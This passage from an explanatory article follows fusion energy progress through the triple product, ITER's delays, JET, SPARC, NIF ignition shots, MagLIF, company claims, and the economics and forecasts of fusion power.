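The nine-year slip in the first row makes the change look worse than it is. The 2025 plasma would have been a brief hydrogen test at 100,000 amperes, less than a hundredth of ITER's full current, followed by a shutdown to install missing parts. The new plan skips that test and starts with a more complete machine. For energy gain, the four-year delay to deuterium–tritium operation matters most. ITER could break the triple-product record sooner, because a deuterium plasma at full current in 2036 would also count.

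ITER blames its delays on the pandemic, the difficulty of making components for the first time, poor quality control and overly optimistic planning. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* that leak tests in late 2021 revealed cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the superconducting magnets. Stress from bending and welding, combined with chlorine left over from silver plating, had caused the cracks. The repair required replacing about 23 kilometres of pipe and lifting an installed module back out of the pit. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator also temporarily halted assembly over radiation shielding. Physics World reported that the 2024 delay would add €5 billion to the cost.

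Assembly has gone better lately. The core consists of nine wedge-shaped modules, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the sixth was installed almost six months early. The seventh followed on 25 and 26 November. It had to fit between two modules already in place, with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The crew expects to install the last two in the first half of 2027 and must then weld the sectors into a single vessel.

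### What JET did instead

Many fusion physicists would object to calling the years after 1997 a stall because they were no longer trying to raise the triple product. JET is the best test of that objection, since it could still use tritium and had once come close to the record.

JET's deuterium–tritium campaigns of 2021 and 2023 were meant to demonstrate long pulses and rehearse ways of running ITER. Wurzel and Hsu point out that they were not designed to set records for gain or triple product. They did set records for fusion energy. One shot in 2021 released 59 megajoules over about five seconds, and one in 2023 released 69 megajoules, five times as much as the 1997 shot with the record gain. The scientific gains of the 2021 and 2023 shots were 0.33 and 0.37, a little over half the 1997 record.

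The 2021 plasma in the table was also much cooler than the 1997 record shot and more than twice as dense, but it held its heat for less than half as long. It was closer to the steady, dense plasma that ITER needs. JET had replaced its carbon wall with beryllium and tungsten, the materials then planned for ITER, so physicists could not simply have repeated the shots of the 1990s. ITER has since dropped beryllium in favour of tungsten.

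The triple products in the table come from other shots in the same campaigns, so they don't correspond exactly to these gains. But the triple product fell by about a third between the two campaigns, while the best gain rose slightly. The ideal energy balance gives a gain of only about 0.2 for the 2023 plasma in the table. It leaves out fast nuclei from the heating beams, which probably explain much of the difference.

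The change of aims explains why JET's later numbers are low, but not why the record stood. JET's best triple product, from 1991, was a twelfth of ITER's projected value, and no choice of experiment could have reached that value in the same machine.

Graziano (2026), in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*, writes that MIT physicists pushed a tokamak farther than anyone ever had on 30 September 2016, C-Mod's last day of operation. Their record was for average plasma pressure. The triple product was 7.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>, less than two-thirds of what C-Mod's predecessor, Alcator C, reached in 1984.

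### Minutes instead of seconds

A tokamak normally drives its plasma current with a transformer, which can do so only for a limited time. A power plant would need pulses lasting hours, or another way to sustain the current. Long pulses also test whether the wall and magnets can withstand the heat, which a one-second pulse hardly does.

Plasma durations have increased quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese tokamak EAST held a plasma in high-confinement mode for 1,066 seconds, and the following month the French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 1,337 seconds, or just over 22 minutes. Both have superconducting magnets, which can stay on without overheating.

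These plasmas are far below the triple-product record. EAST's best value in the compilation, from 2015, is 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>, about 1/80 of TFTR's. EAST's energy confinement time was 45 milliseconds in the 2018 shot in the table. If the 2025 plasma had a similar confinement time, the heating system had to replace all of the plasma's heat more than 20,000 times.

Wendelstein 7-X comes closest to combining a high triple product with a long pulse. As a stellarator it doesn't need a large current in the plasma, so its pulse length isn't limited by a transformer. In May 2025 its operators sustained a high triple product for 43 seconds by firing frozen hydrogen pellets into the plasma while microwaves heated it. They claimed a record for plasmas of that length, surpassing the tokamaks, but the 1990s tokamaks remain well ahead for short pulses.

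A power plant needs to sustain a high triple product for a long time, so these results are real progress, even though the triple product doesn't measure how long the plasma lasts.

### SPARC and the case for calling it a stall

The other way to raise the triple product was to strengthen the magnetic field. The scaling law favours field strength even more than size, so a small machine with very strong magnets could match a large one. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC in Massachusetts with magnets made from newer superconductors, which can carry large currents in much stronger fields. SPARC's radius is 1.85 metres, less than a third of ITER's, and its top field is 12.2 tesla, compared with ITER's 5.3.

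The scaling law gives a rough check on SPARC's projected confinement time of 0.77 seconds. Starting from ITER's 3.7 seconds and substituting SPARC's radius, field and density gives about 0.75 seconds. The projection is therefore consistent with past tokamaks, but the agreement isn't independent evidence, because designers use the same kind of formula to make such projections. No tokamak has yet run at SPARC's field with a plasma so close to ignition.

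*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) quotes Phil Snyder, CFS's head of plasma physics, as saying that SPARC's design gain is above 10, so a gain above 1 should not be very difficult. CFS could aim for that with the full field and ordinary confinement, or with a lower field in H-mode. Its engineers have tested 13 of the main magnets and found them nearly identical. Shankland works for CFS, and tests of individual magnets don't show how a complete tokamak will behave, but the tests do resolve what CFS says was reviewers' main worry about the design.

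The company presents SPARC's physics as more certain than its schedule. In 2021 it was aiming for net energy by 2025. Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026) quotes the company's marketing chief as saying that SPARC was about 70 per cent complete and would switch on in 2027. In July 2026 the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, put it at about 80 per cent and offered no new completion date, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. A month later Shankland wrote that operation would begin "in coming months". The first plasmas will be at low power, so a triple-product record would come some time after SPARC starts.

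It is therefore fair to say that the record stalled, but not that the physics did. Because of how tokamaks behave, a tenfold rise needed either a much larger machine or much stronger magnets, which made the next step expensive. Governments took decades to agree on, fund and build the larger machine, and the stronger magnets became available only recently. If plasma physics had been the obstacle, a new, larger tokamak would probably have fallen short of its projected confinement, but no tokamak that could test this has run yet. SPARC will probably be the first. If its confinement time is well below 0.77 seconds, physics was a larger part of the cause than this section suggests.

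## 2021–2026: laser ignition and the limits of the triple product

While the tokamak record remained unchanged, the laser at NIF became the first machine to pass scientific breakeven. In August 2021 a shot released 1.3 megajoules of fusion energy, 0.69 times the laser energy. Another released about 1.5 times the laser energy in December 2022, and one in April 2025 released 4.13 times. Nobody could have recognized this success from the triple product. A NIF shot in August 2017 had a slightly higher triple product than the August 2021 shot but released about a twenty-fifth as much energy.

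### Two meanings of ignition

Only the hot spot at the centre of a NIF capsule has to reach fusion temperature during the implosion. The fuel around it stays colder and much denser, because compressing cold fuel takes far less energy than compressing hot fuel. Alpha particles produced in the hot spot deposit most of their energy there, heating it further. Heat and escaping alpha particles also boil fuel off the inner surface of the dense layer into the hot spot. If the alpha particles heat the hot spot faster than expansion, radiation and conduction cool it, the burn spreads outward through the dense fuel.

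For the start of this process, hot-spot ignition, Wurzel and Hsu use a criterion from the physicist Alison Christopherson and two colleagues. It compares the energy that the alphas have left in the hot spot by the moment of peak fusion with the heat the hot spot holds at that moment:

½ × *θ* × *A* / *H* ≥ 1.4

*A* is the energy of all the alphas produced in the shot, *θ* is the share of it that stays in the hot spot (0.93 at NIF), and *H* is the hot spot's heat. The formula includes a factor of one half because only about half of the alphas have given up their energy by then.

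The criterion turns into a triple product with the algebra of Lawson's balance. In the ideal case the alphas only have to match the stored heat, so (*n*²/4) ⟨σ*v*⟩ *E*<sub>α</sub> *τ* = 3*nT*. Christopherson's condition multiplies the required density × time by 2 × 1.4/0.93, or 3. Multiplying by temperature as well gives

*nTτ* = 36 *T*² / (⟨σ*v*⟩ *E*<sub>α</sub>)

Here *τ* is the duration of the burn, measured between the times when the fusion rate is at half its peak. The threshold is about 2.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> keV s per cubic metre at 4 keV, but 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> at 10 keV.

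A 1997 review for the US National Academies used a simpler definition, under which a capsule ignites if its fusion energy exceeds the laser energy, which is a scientific gain above 1. The August 2021 shot achieved hot-spot ignition but did not meet the Academies' definition, and the December 2022 shot met both, so some people date ignition at NIF to 2021 and others to 2022. For a tokamak, ignition instead means that the plasma runs steadily without outside heating.

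### The shots that crossed breakeven

A gain above 1 had been NIF's goal since it opened in 2009, according to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026). For years its shots fell far short. One of the better ones in 2013 released 14 kilojoules, less than a hundredth of the laser energy. The table lists the shots from August 2021 to April 2025 in Wurzel and Hsu's compilation, with missing energies filled in from IFPiLM's *Igniting the future*.

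| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| September 2022 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.59 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| November 2024 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
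| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

The gain of 0.69 in August 2021 understates the capsule's performance, because most of the laser energy never reached the capsule. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022), which runs NIF, reported that the capsule produced about six times as much energy as it absorbed from the X-rays. The fuel inside absorbs even less, typically 0.9 per cent of the laser energy, which would make the fuel gain about 77.

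The February and April 2025 shots used the same design, yet the second released 72 per cent more energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser pulse. Near ignition, small improvements raise the alpha heating, which raises the temperature, which raises the alpha heating again. The same feedback magnifies the effects of small defects, so the energy released by one record shot is a poor guide to how much the next will release.

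Both shots also used a new kind of capsule. NIF's capsules have a dense carbon shell containing a little tungsten, which shields the fuel from X-rays that would heat it too early. In the older capsules, the tungsten sat in a thin layer with sharp edges. Simulations showed that the abrupt density changes at those edges could set off instabilities that mix shell material into the fuel and cool it. In the new capsules, the tungsten content rises and falls gradually. The Russian-language article *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) reported in November that this produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the older shell. The hot spot in the 8.6-megajoule shot reached 20.1 keV, nearly twice the temperature of August 2021.

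Later shots have served other purposes. A shot in June 2025 tested windows in the metal can and released 2.4 megajoules. Another that October exposed plutonium samples to a 3.6-megajoule fusion reaction, because the US government built NIF mainly to maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions. The record of 8.6 megajoules still stood in November 2026.

Debris has damaged the laser's final optics, and Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reports that the laboratory temporarily cut the maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it refurbishes the worst affected of the 192 beamlines. In April, the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, announced that it had approved an upgrade (NNSA, 2026). If the upgrade is funded, the laboratory expects it to raise the laser energy to 2.6 megajoules and allow more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain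 of about 12, from 2032.

### The same triple product, 25 times the energy

Three shots from the compilation show that the triple product stopped tracking the fusion energy. The thresholds come from the formula for hot-spot ignition.

| | August 2017 | February 2021 | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion temperature (keV) | 4.5 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Pressure (billion atmospheres) | 360 | 300 | 560 |
| Duration of burn (trillionths of a second) | 154 | 137 | 89 |
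| Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Threshold at that temperature | 2.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Fusion energy (MJ) | 0.053 | 0.17 | 1.3 |

The triple product is proportional to pressure × time. Between August 2017 and August 2021 the pressure rose 56 per cent and the burn time fell 42 per cent, so the two changes nearly cancelled. Alpha particles caused both changes by heating the fuel, which raised its pressure and blew it apart sooner. A hot gas expands at roughly its speed of sound, which rises with the square root of temperature. The temperature rose 2.4-fold, so the burn should have shortened by a factor of about 1.6, from 154 trillionths of a second to 99. The measured value was 89. The two shots used different capsules, so the agreement is partly luck, but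 the mechanism accounts for most of the change.

Fusion energy rises much more steeply with temperature than the triple product does. From 4.5 to 10.9 keV, the D–T reactivity rises about 15-fold. The density fell by a third, which cut the fusion rate by 60 per cent, and the burn was shorter. Together these changes raised the energy released per cubic metre only about 3.5-fold. The remaining factor of seven must have come mainly from more fuel taking part, through a larger hot spot and the burn spreading into the surrounding layer. The triple product describes the hot spot and has no term for how much fuel burns.

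The triple product had become a misleading measure of progress before ignition. The February 2021 shot released three times as much energy as the August 2017 shot, although its triple product was about a quarter lower. The energy released was more closely related to how each shot compared with its threshold. The 2017 shot reached about three-quarters of its threshold, the February 2021 shot slightly more, and the August 2021 shot nearly twice its threshold. The triple product and the temperature together would have been enough to rank the three shots correctly.

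Wurzel and Hsu report that the triple product falls in NIF's best shots, because a stronger burn breaks the fuel up faster, so it no longer tracks progress there. They therefore end NIF's triple-product series with August 2021 and add a chart of scientific gain against date for later shots. For machines that perform better still, they suggest using wall-plug gain. The chart of scientific gain includes only fusion energy actually released, which excludes equivalent gains calculated from deuterium shots.

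The triple product measures distance to a threshold, so it naturally loses its use once a machine has passed that threshold. At NIF, however, it stopped rising just before then, while the researchers were making their fastest progress. Anyone who followed only the triple product would have concluded that NIF had been stuck for four years.

### What the laser draws from the grid

NIF's scientific gain doesn't count the electricity used to produce the laser light. Popular Science's *How a US lab created energy with fusion—again* put this at 300 megajoules for the December 2022 shot. The laser delivered 2.05 megajoules, so it was about 0.7 per cent efficient. The fusion yield was 3.15 megajoules, which gives a wall-plug gain of 3.15/300, or about 0.01. If the April 2025 shot used the same amount of electricity, its wall-plug gain was about 0.03. The designers planned for capacitors that store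 about 400 megajoules, and using that figure would lower both gains by a quarter.

Measured the same way, over a whole pulse, JET's record shot had a wall-plug gain of about 0.001, roughly a twentieth of the gain of NIF's best shot. Both are far below the 2.4 at which a laser plant starts to produce net electricity. A 10 per cent efficient laser, which Wurzel and Hsu expect a power plant to have, would raise NIF's April 2025 figure to 0.4. The capsule would still need to release six times as much energy to reach 2.4.

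A plant also has to fire repeatedly and cheaply. With a 2-megajoule laser that is 10 per cent efficient and a capsule with a gain of 100, each shot would use 20 megajoules of electricity and produce 202 megajoules of heat. A steam turbine would turn that heat into 81 megajoules of electricity, leaving 61 megajoules, or about 17 kilowatt-hours, to sell. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, each shot would earn 85 cents.

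To sell 1,000 megawatts, the plant would have to fire 16 times a second and use 1.4 million targets a day. If it spends a quarter of its income on targets, each can cost about 20 cents. NIF fires about once a day. In MeteoWeb's *Raggi gamma ed elettroni da laser* (2026), Fabrizio Consoli, an Italian physicist who ran an experiment at NIF, says each test costs about a million dollars. The record shot's 8.6 megajoules would be worth 12 cents if all of it were electricity.

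A higher gain makes this easier. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *In the News* (2025) reports an estimate by First Light Fusion, a British company, that competitive electricity needs a gain of at least 200. In the same calculation, a gain of 200 raises the income from a shot to nearly $2 and lowers the rate to seven shots a second. First Light had an interest in a high estimate because it was promoting a high-gain design at the time, but the arithmetic supports its general point.

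NIF was not designed to do any of this. Its roadmap includes a successor that could release more than 200 megajoules per shot in the 2040s. Some of the people who reached breakeven at NIF are trying to move faster than that. Annie Kritcher, who reported the 2022 result, has co-founded Inertia, a company that wants to develop cheap lasers and targets. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Fusion roundup*, Inertia planned to spend four years refining its designs before starting to build a demonstration plant.

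### MagLIF and the value of 10<sup>21</sup>

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico runs an experiment called MagLIF (magnetized liner inertial fusion). A very large current, lasting a fraction of a millionth of a second, crushes a small metal cylinder filled with magnetized fuel. The magnetic field slows the loss of heat to the cylinder's wall. In a 2018 shot, whose results the team published in 2022, the triple product reached 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup>, higher than in any tokamak.

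The temperature was only 2.6 keV. On Wurzel and Hsu's chart of records against time, the shot lies on the line marked for a scientific gain of 1, and they warn that the line assumes about 20 keV. Lawson's balance gives the fuel gain for an ideal D–T plasma at each set of conditions:

| Plasma | Ion temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | Fuel gain in the ideal balance |
|---|---|---|---|
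| MagLIF, 2018 | 2.6 | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.2 |
| The same triple product at a better temperature | 14 | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3 |
| ST40 (Tokamak Energy), 2022 | 9.6 | 6.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.01 |
| FuZE (Zap Energy), 2022 | 2.4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.0002 |

MagLIF's gain would be about fifteen times higher at 14 keV. The two company machines, ST40 and FuZE, show the same effect. FuZE squeezes a thin column of plasma with the plasma's own current. ST40's triple product is five times FuZE's, but its ideal gain is about fifty times higher.

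MagLIF is still a strong result. Its product of density and confinement time is well beyond any tokamak's, and its gain would rise quickly if the fuel were heated further. But the experiment used pure deuterium, so there is no measured D–T gain to compare with the calculated one.

### How companies use the measure

Pacific Fusion, an American company founded in 2023, wants to build a larger and more efficient machine on the same principle as Sandia's. The company's *Clarity and transparency on the path to fusion energy* lists five milestones for judging any fusion company: a scientific proof of concept, scientific gain, net facility gain, net electricity, and affordable electricity. Facility gain is the fusion energy divided by all the energy stored in the machine, and the company estimates that net electricity requires a facility gain of 3 to 4. It aims to reach scientific gain and net facility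 gain by 2030.

The company counts the first milestone as achieved, based on Sandia's MagLIF results. It cites a triple product above 10<sup>21</sup> and calls it the second-highest, but does not give the temperature, 2.6 keV, beside it. It does explain in a footnote that the fuel must also exceed a minimum temperature. The milestone requires only a triple product of about 10<sup>19</sup> and a temperature above 1 keV. A D–T plasma that barely met both requirements would have a fuel gain of about 0.0001.

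Whether MagLIF ranks second depends on how the triple product is calculated for laser shots. In Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables, three shots at OMEGA, a laser at the University of Rochester, have higher triple products than MagLIF, and the earliest of them dates from 2015. Their first edition divided laser burn times by three before calculating the triple product, which put the 2015 shot at about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup>, below MagLIF. The new edition uses the full burn times and raises the ignition threshold threefold instead, which moves the 2015 shot above MagLIF.

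Pacific Fusion's hardware is at an earlier stage. Its design needs about 156 identical modules, each delivering a peak of about 2 terawatts, to drive 60 million amperes through a target. According to POWER, the company completed a prototype in June 2026 that delivers about 0.44 terawatts. It broke ground on its site in Albuquerque in August. Its milestones are a better guide than the triple product alone, because the later ones include the machine's efficiency and the price of the electricity, and the public can see if a company misses them.

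The Canadian company General Fusion (2026) announced on 8 October that its machine LM26 had heated electrons to 1.1 keV, about 12.6 million degrees. LM26 squeezes a magnetized plasma with a metal wall over milliseconds, which is slow for such a scheme. The UK Atomic Energy Authority helped measure the temperature by scattering laser light off the plasma and is a co-author of the paper, which the company has submitted for peer review.

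Compression heats a plasma only if it happens faster than the plasma loses heat. In an earlier General Fusion experiment that Wurzel and Hsu analyzed, compression took 139 microseconds but the electrons lost their heat in about 50, so their temperature did not rise. If the new result holds up, the company has fixed this defect in its method.

But fusion depends on the temperature of the ions. American News Group's *The Unconventional Route to Fusion Power Just Hit a World First*, a promotional article, reports that the ions reached up to twice their starting temperature. If they started near the 0.4 keV that an earlier General Fusion machine reached, they ended at about 0.8 keV at most. For comparison, electrons in the T-3 tokamak were at 1.05 keV in 1969. General Fusion's next targets are 10 keV and then the Lawson criterion, which it defines as the conditions for net fusion energy in the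 plasma. According to Nuclear News' *General Fusion presses toward goal of magneto-inertial breakeven by 2026* (2023), the company had planned to pass 100 million degrees by 2025.

Helion, an American company, also claimed a temperature record in 2026. Temperature is one of the three factors in the triple product, and the other two matter at least as much for Helion because it intends to fuse deuterium with helium-3. That fuel needs a triple product 18 times that of D–T to ignite, and a plasma hot enough for a D–T reactor would be far too cool for it.

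### Checking a triple-product claim

Wurzel and Hsu's compilation is the obvious place to check such claims, though both have ties to the industry. Wurzel runs Fusion Energy Base, a website he built largely for investors. Hsu now works for Lowercarbon Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in fusion. Both say that investors as well as researchers asked for the update. They have limited the risk of bias by relying mostly on peer-reviewed publications and by publishing their data and code. They include NIF's shots since 2023, but point out that no journal had yet published the details. They also mark the entries that rest on assumptions, including those for companies, such as FuZE's triple product. The Zap Energy team measured electron temperature and density, and Wurzel and Hsu assumed that the ions matched. They estimated the confinement time from how fast plasma flows out of the column,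 an assumption they say needs more study.

A reader who meets a new claim can ask much the same things that they do:

- What was the ion temperature, and for D–T does it lie between about 10 and 30 keV?
- Did the density, temperature and time come from the same shot, and did anyone measure all three for the ions?
- Is the time an energy confinement time, or the length of the pulse? For a laser shot, has the author divided the burn time by three?
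- Which fuel does the company intend to use, and which threshold is it comparing itself with? A tokamak, a laser capsule and an ideal plasma have different ones.
- Has anyone outside the company checked the measurement, and has a journal accepted the paper?

Once a machine runs on D–T and produces appreciable fusion energy, the useful figures are the fusion energy, the energy delivered to the fuel or target, and the electricity the machine drew, rather than the triple product. NIF's best shot produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy with 2.08 megajoules delivered to the target, and the machine drew roughly 300 megajoules of electricity.

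## Why a rising measure did not bring a power plant at the same pace

Between 1957 and 1995 the triple product rose 880,000-fold, and in 2022 a laser passed scientific breakeven. Still, nobody sells electricity from fusion.

### What a plasma record leaves untested

A power plant needs a high triple product, but it also needs several things that researchers can ignore for decades while raising the triple product in experiments. Wurzel and Hsu rank economics and social acceptance alongside energy gain, and warn against giving any of the three too much or too little weight.

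JET's D–T shots of 1997 released 675 megajoules, or about 3.4 megajoules for each of its roughly 200 square metres of wall. Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, assume that the wall of a D–T plant could take about 99 million megajoules per square metre, about 30 million times JET's dose, before neutron damage forced the operators to replace it. They note that engineers have little or no direct data on the true limit. At the power a profitable plant would need, such a wall would last between 0.6 and 1.5 years. According to Commercial Fusion's *first wall durability could undermine fusion economics*, that is long enough for pilot plants, which only have to run until they show net energy, but not for a plant that sells electricity around the clock. A plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would also burn about 56 kilograms of tritium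 a year. At that rate, the 20 grams that JET held would last about three hours, so the plant would have to breed tritium as fast as it burned it. No fusion machine has yet run like a power plant, so nobody knows how often one would break down or how long repairs would take.

Whyte and colleagues have tried to put some of these requirements into one number modelled on Lawson's. Lawson counted the power gained and lost in each cubic metre of plasma. They count the money earned and spent on each square metre of the surface around the plasma, since all the fusion energy has to cross that surface in any design. Their economic gain is

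*Q*<sub>econ</sub> = income from energy / (fuel targets + wall replacement + construction, financing and fixed running costs)

In the illustrative case, the plant sells energy at $100 per megawatt-hour and turns 40 per cent of its fusion power into net output. It costs $10 million per square metre of wall to build, repaid over 30 years at 2 per cent interest above inflation. Each replacement wall costs $300,000 per square metre and takes about five weeks to install. If 4 megawatts of fusion power cross each square metre, the plant earns $1.24 million per square metre a year. Wall replacement costs $0.34 million a year and fixed costs are $0.45 million, so the economic gain, which is revenue divided by cost, is about 1.6. The plant would break even at 1.9 megawatts per square metre, whereas ITER is meant to reach about 0.7.

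Whyte and colleagues call an economic gain above 1 "necessary, but insufficient", because their calculation leaves out some costs, including licensing and development. Designers can use economic gain to compare planned plants, but it is not yet a measure of progress, because nobody has measured most of its ten inputs on a fusion machine.

### No electricity until the top of the curve

Even if the plasma were the only problem, the electricity would not grow in step with the triple product. Take the example plant from the comparison of energy gains, which feeds back 100 megawatts of its own electricity and has a 40 per cent efficient turbine, and give it an ideal D–T plasma at 14 keV. Lawson's balance then gives the following:

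| Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | Scientific gain | Electricity generated (MW) | Left after feeding back 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.000002 | 28 | −72 |
| 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.002 | 28 | −72 |
| 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.24 | 35 | −65 |
| 7.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.8 | 77 | −23 |
| 1.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.6 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 4.3 | 149 | 49 |
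| 2.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 10 | 308 | 208 |

The first thousandfold rise adds about 60 kilowatts, too little to show in the table. After a 500,000-fold rise, to the value TFTR reached in 1995, the plant still runs at a loss. (TFTR reached that value at a much higher temperature, where the gain is lower.) The next doubling, from 1.0 to 2.0 × 10<sup>21</sup>, takes the plant's net output from zero to 208 megawatts. Impurities and uneven profiles would raise the threshold without changing the shape of the curve.

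Above the threshold, raising the gain further soon brings little benefit. At a scientific gain of 10, this plant sells electricity equal to 30 per cent of its fusion power, and at 20 it sells 35 per cent. It could never sell more than 40 per cent, however high the gain.

The other requirements also have thresholds, and a plant has to meet them all at the same time. Whyte and colleagues describe "cliffs" in their model, where a small change in one input makes a design unprofitable. In their example, each megawatt-year of fusion energy earns about $350,000 and wears out $96,000 worth of wall. If the wall lasted about a quarter as long, the wear would cost $375,000 and every extra megawatt would lose money. No improvement in confinement could make that plant profitable, because the model already counts 40 per cent of the fusion power as net output.

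### The last factor of ten

Charts of the triple product use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upward multiplies the value by ten, because an ordinary scale could not show both ZETA and TFTR legibly. ITER's projected value is just under seven such steps above ZETA's, so the rise from TFTR to ITER takes up only the last seventh of the chart. On an ordinary scale, TFTR would be about a ninth of the way up, and every machine before 1980 would be close to zero.

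Neither scale measures cost. Whyte and colleagues put the cost of JET and TFTR at about $1 billion each and ITER at about $33 billion, so the short last step costs over 30 times as much as either earlier machine.

ITER's cost also reflects how its seven partners chose to build it, and SPARC may turn out far cheaper. ChinaTalk's *Fusion's DeepSeek Moment?* estimates SPARC's cost at about $500 million, up from $400 million in 2018, and SPARC's projected triple product is nearly eight times TFTR's. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised several times that sum, so the estimate probably leaves out much of the work on the magnets. If SPARC performs as projected, the last tenfold increase in the triple product will have been expensive mainly for projects that had to use weaker magnets.

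### Growth that someone had to pay for

From the 1970s on, laboratories raised the triple product largely by building bigger machines with more heating power, which required budgets that could not keep growing. American spending on fusion rose 13-fold between 1967 and 1977. At that rate, it would have reached about $55 billion a year by 1997, more than 100 times its actual peak.

According to the Institute for Progress, the government cancelled TFTR's first planned successor, which was meant to ignite, in 1990. It cancelled a cheaper alternative in 1991 and a still smaller machine after the budget cuts of 1996. The proposals shrank each time, although the scaling law favoured larger machines. Laser fusion also became expensive. NIF was supposed to cost $2.1 billion and open in 2002, but it cost $4 billion and opened in 2009.

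Bigger machines also slowed down learning. In the 1970s, a physicist could see several generations of tokamaks in a decade, and Princeton had two within three years of the British test of T-3. ITER's partners began design work in 1988 and expect their first D–T plasma in 2039, by which time physicists who joined at the start will have retired.

### Seventy years of forecasts

People were predicting fusion power before they had a triple product to extrapolate. Lyman Spitzer, who founded Princeton's programme in 1951, planned three stellarators of increasing size, the last essentially a prototype power reactor. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that within two decades somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. The table lists these alongside later forecasts.

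| Date | Forecast | Assumption about money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Spitzer: prototype reactor running within a decade | Funding for three machines in turn | The third machine reached about 1 million degrees instead of 100 million |
| 1955 | Bhabha: controlled fusion within two decades | No particular budget | Nobody reached scientific breakeven until 2022 |
| Early 1970s | Robert Hirsch, head of the US programme: breakeven within ten years | Large new machines | TFTR opened in 1982 and reached a gain of 0.28 |
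| 1976 | US planners: demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005 | A larger budget, with earlier dates for more money | The money never came |
| 1980 | US law: demonstration plant by 2000 | A doubled budget | The money never came |
| 2018 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems: net energy from SPARC in 2025 | Private investment | Switch-on slipped to 2027 |

Fusion researchers often reply that the programmes assumed in the forecasts were never funded. Their best evidence is the 1976 plan, which laid out several programmes, each with its own budget and date, and one option that continued the spending of the time and led to no reactor. That option is now called "fusion never". American funding has stayed below that level since its peak in the 1980s, and no American demonstration plant exists, so the only forecast in the plan that has been tested was correct.

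The reply works less well for the other forecasts. Spitzer got his money. American spending on fusion rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958. He was wrong about the physics because he treated the plasma as a collection of independent particles, and it turned out to be turbulent. Governments also paid for the machines that Hirsch's generation designed to reach breakeven, but none of them did.

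Investors have put $14.2 billion into fusion companies since 2021, including $4.5 billion in the year to July 2026, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power*. SPARC's two-year delay is short compared with ITER's, but it cannot be blamed on a shortage of funds. Helion still plans to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028, as TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reported in September. But in *Too cheap to meter?*, Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that fusion plants will operate in the next few decades.

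The triple product itself was a poor basis for forecasts. Anyone who extended its rapid growth in the 1970s from Alcator A would have expected a tokamak to ignite in about 1985, and extrapolating from TFTR worked no better. The curve shows what laboratories achieved, but not the size or price of the next machine. The planners of 1976 did better because they attached a budget to every date.

### How quickly costs might fall

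Even if the physics works, electricity from the first fusion plant will probably be expensive. People usually hope that later plants will cost less as builders gain experience. Economists measure this with the experience rate, the percentage by which the cost falls each time the total number built doubles.

In March 2026, Lingxi Tang, Tobias Schmidt and colleagues at ETH Zurich published an estimate in *Nature Energy* of how quickly fusion's costs might fall. They could not measure a rate because no commercial plant exists. In other technologies, costs tend to fall more slowly when units are large, designs are complex and each project needs customising, so they asked fusion experts to rate fusion plants on those three features. Flanakin's *Is Fusion Finally Overcoming Its Challenges?* gives the resulting rate as 2 to 8 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for solar modules, 20 for lithium-ion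 batteries and 12 for onshore wind. Earlier studies had assumed 8 to 20 per cent for fusion, according to Domani's *La fusione nucleare conviene?*. Tang told IET's *fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* that hers was the first range based on evidence.

If cost fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of the number of plants built, the hundredth plant would cost 77 per cent less than the first. At 8 per cent it would cost 43 per cent less, and at 2 per cent only 13 per cent less.

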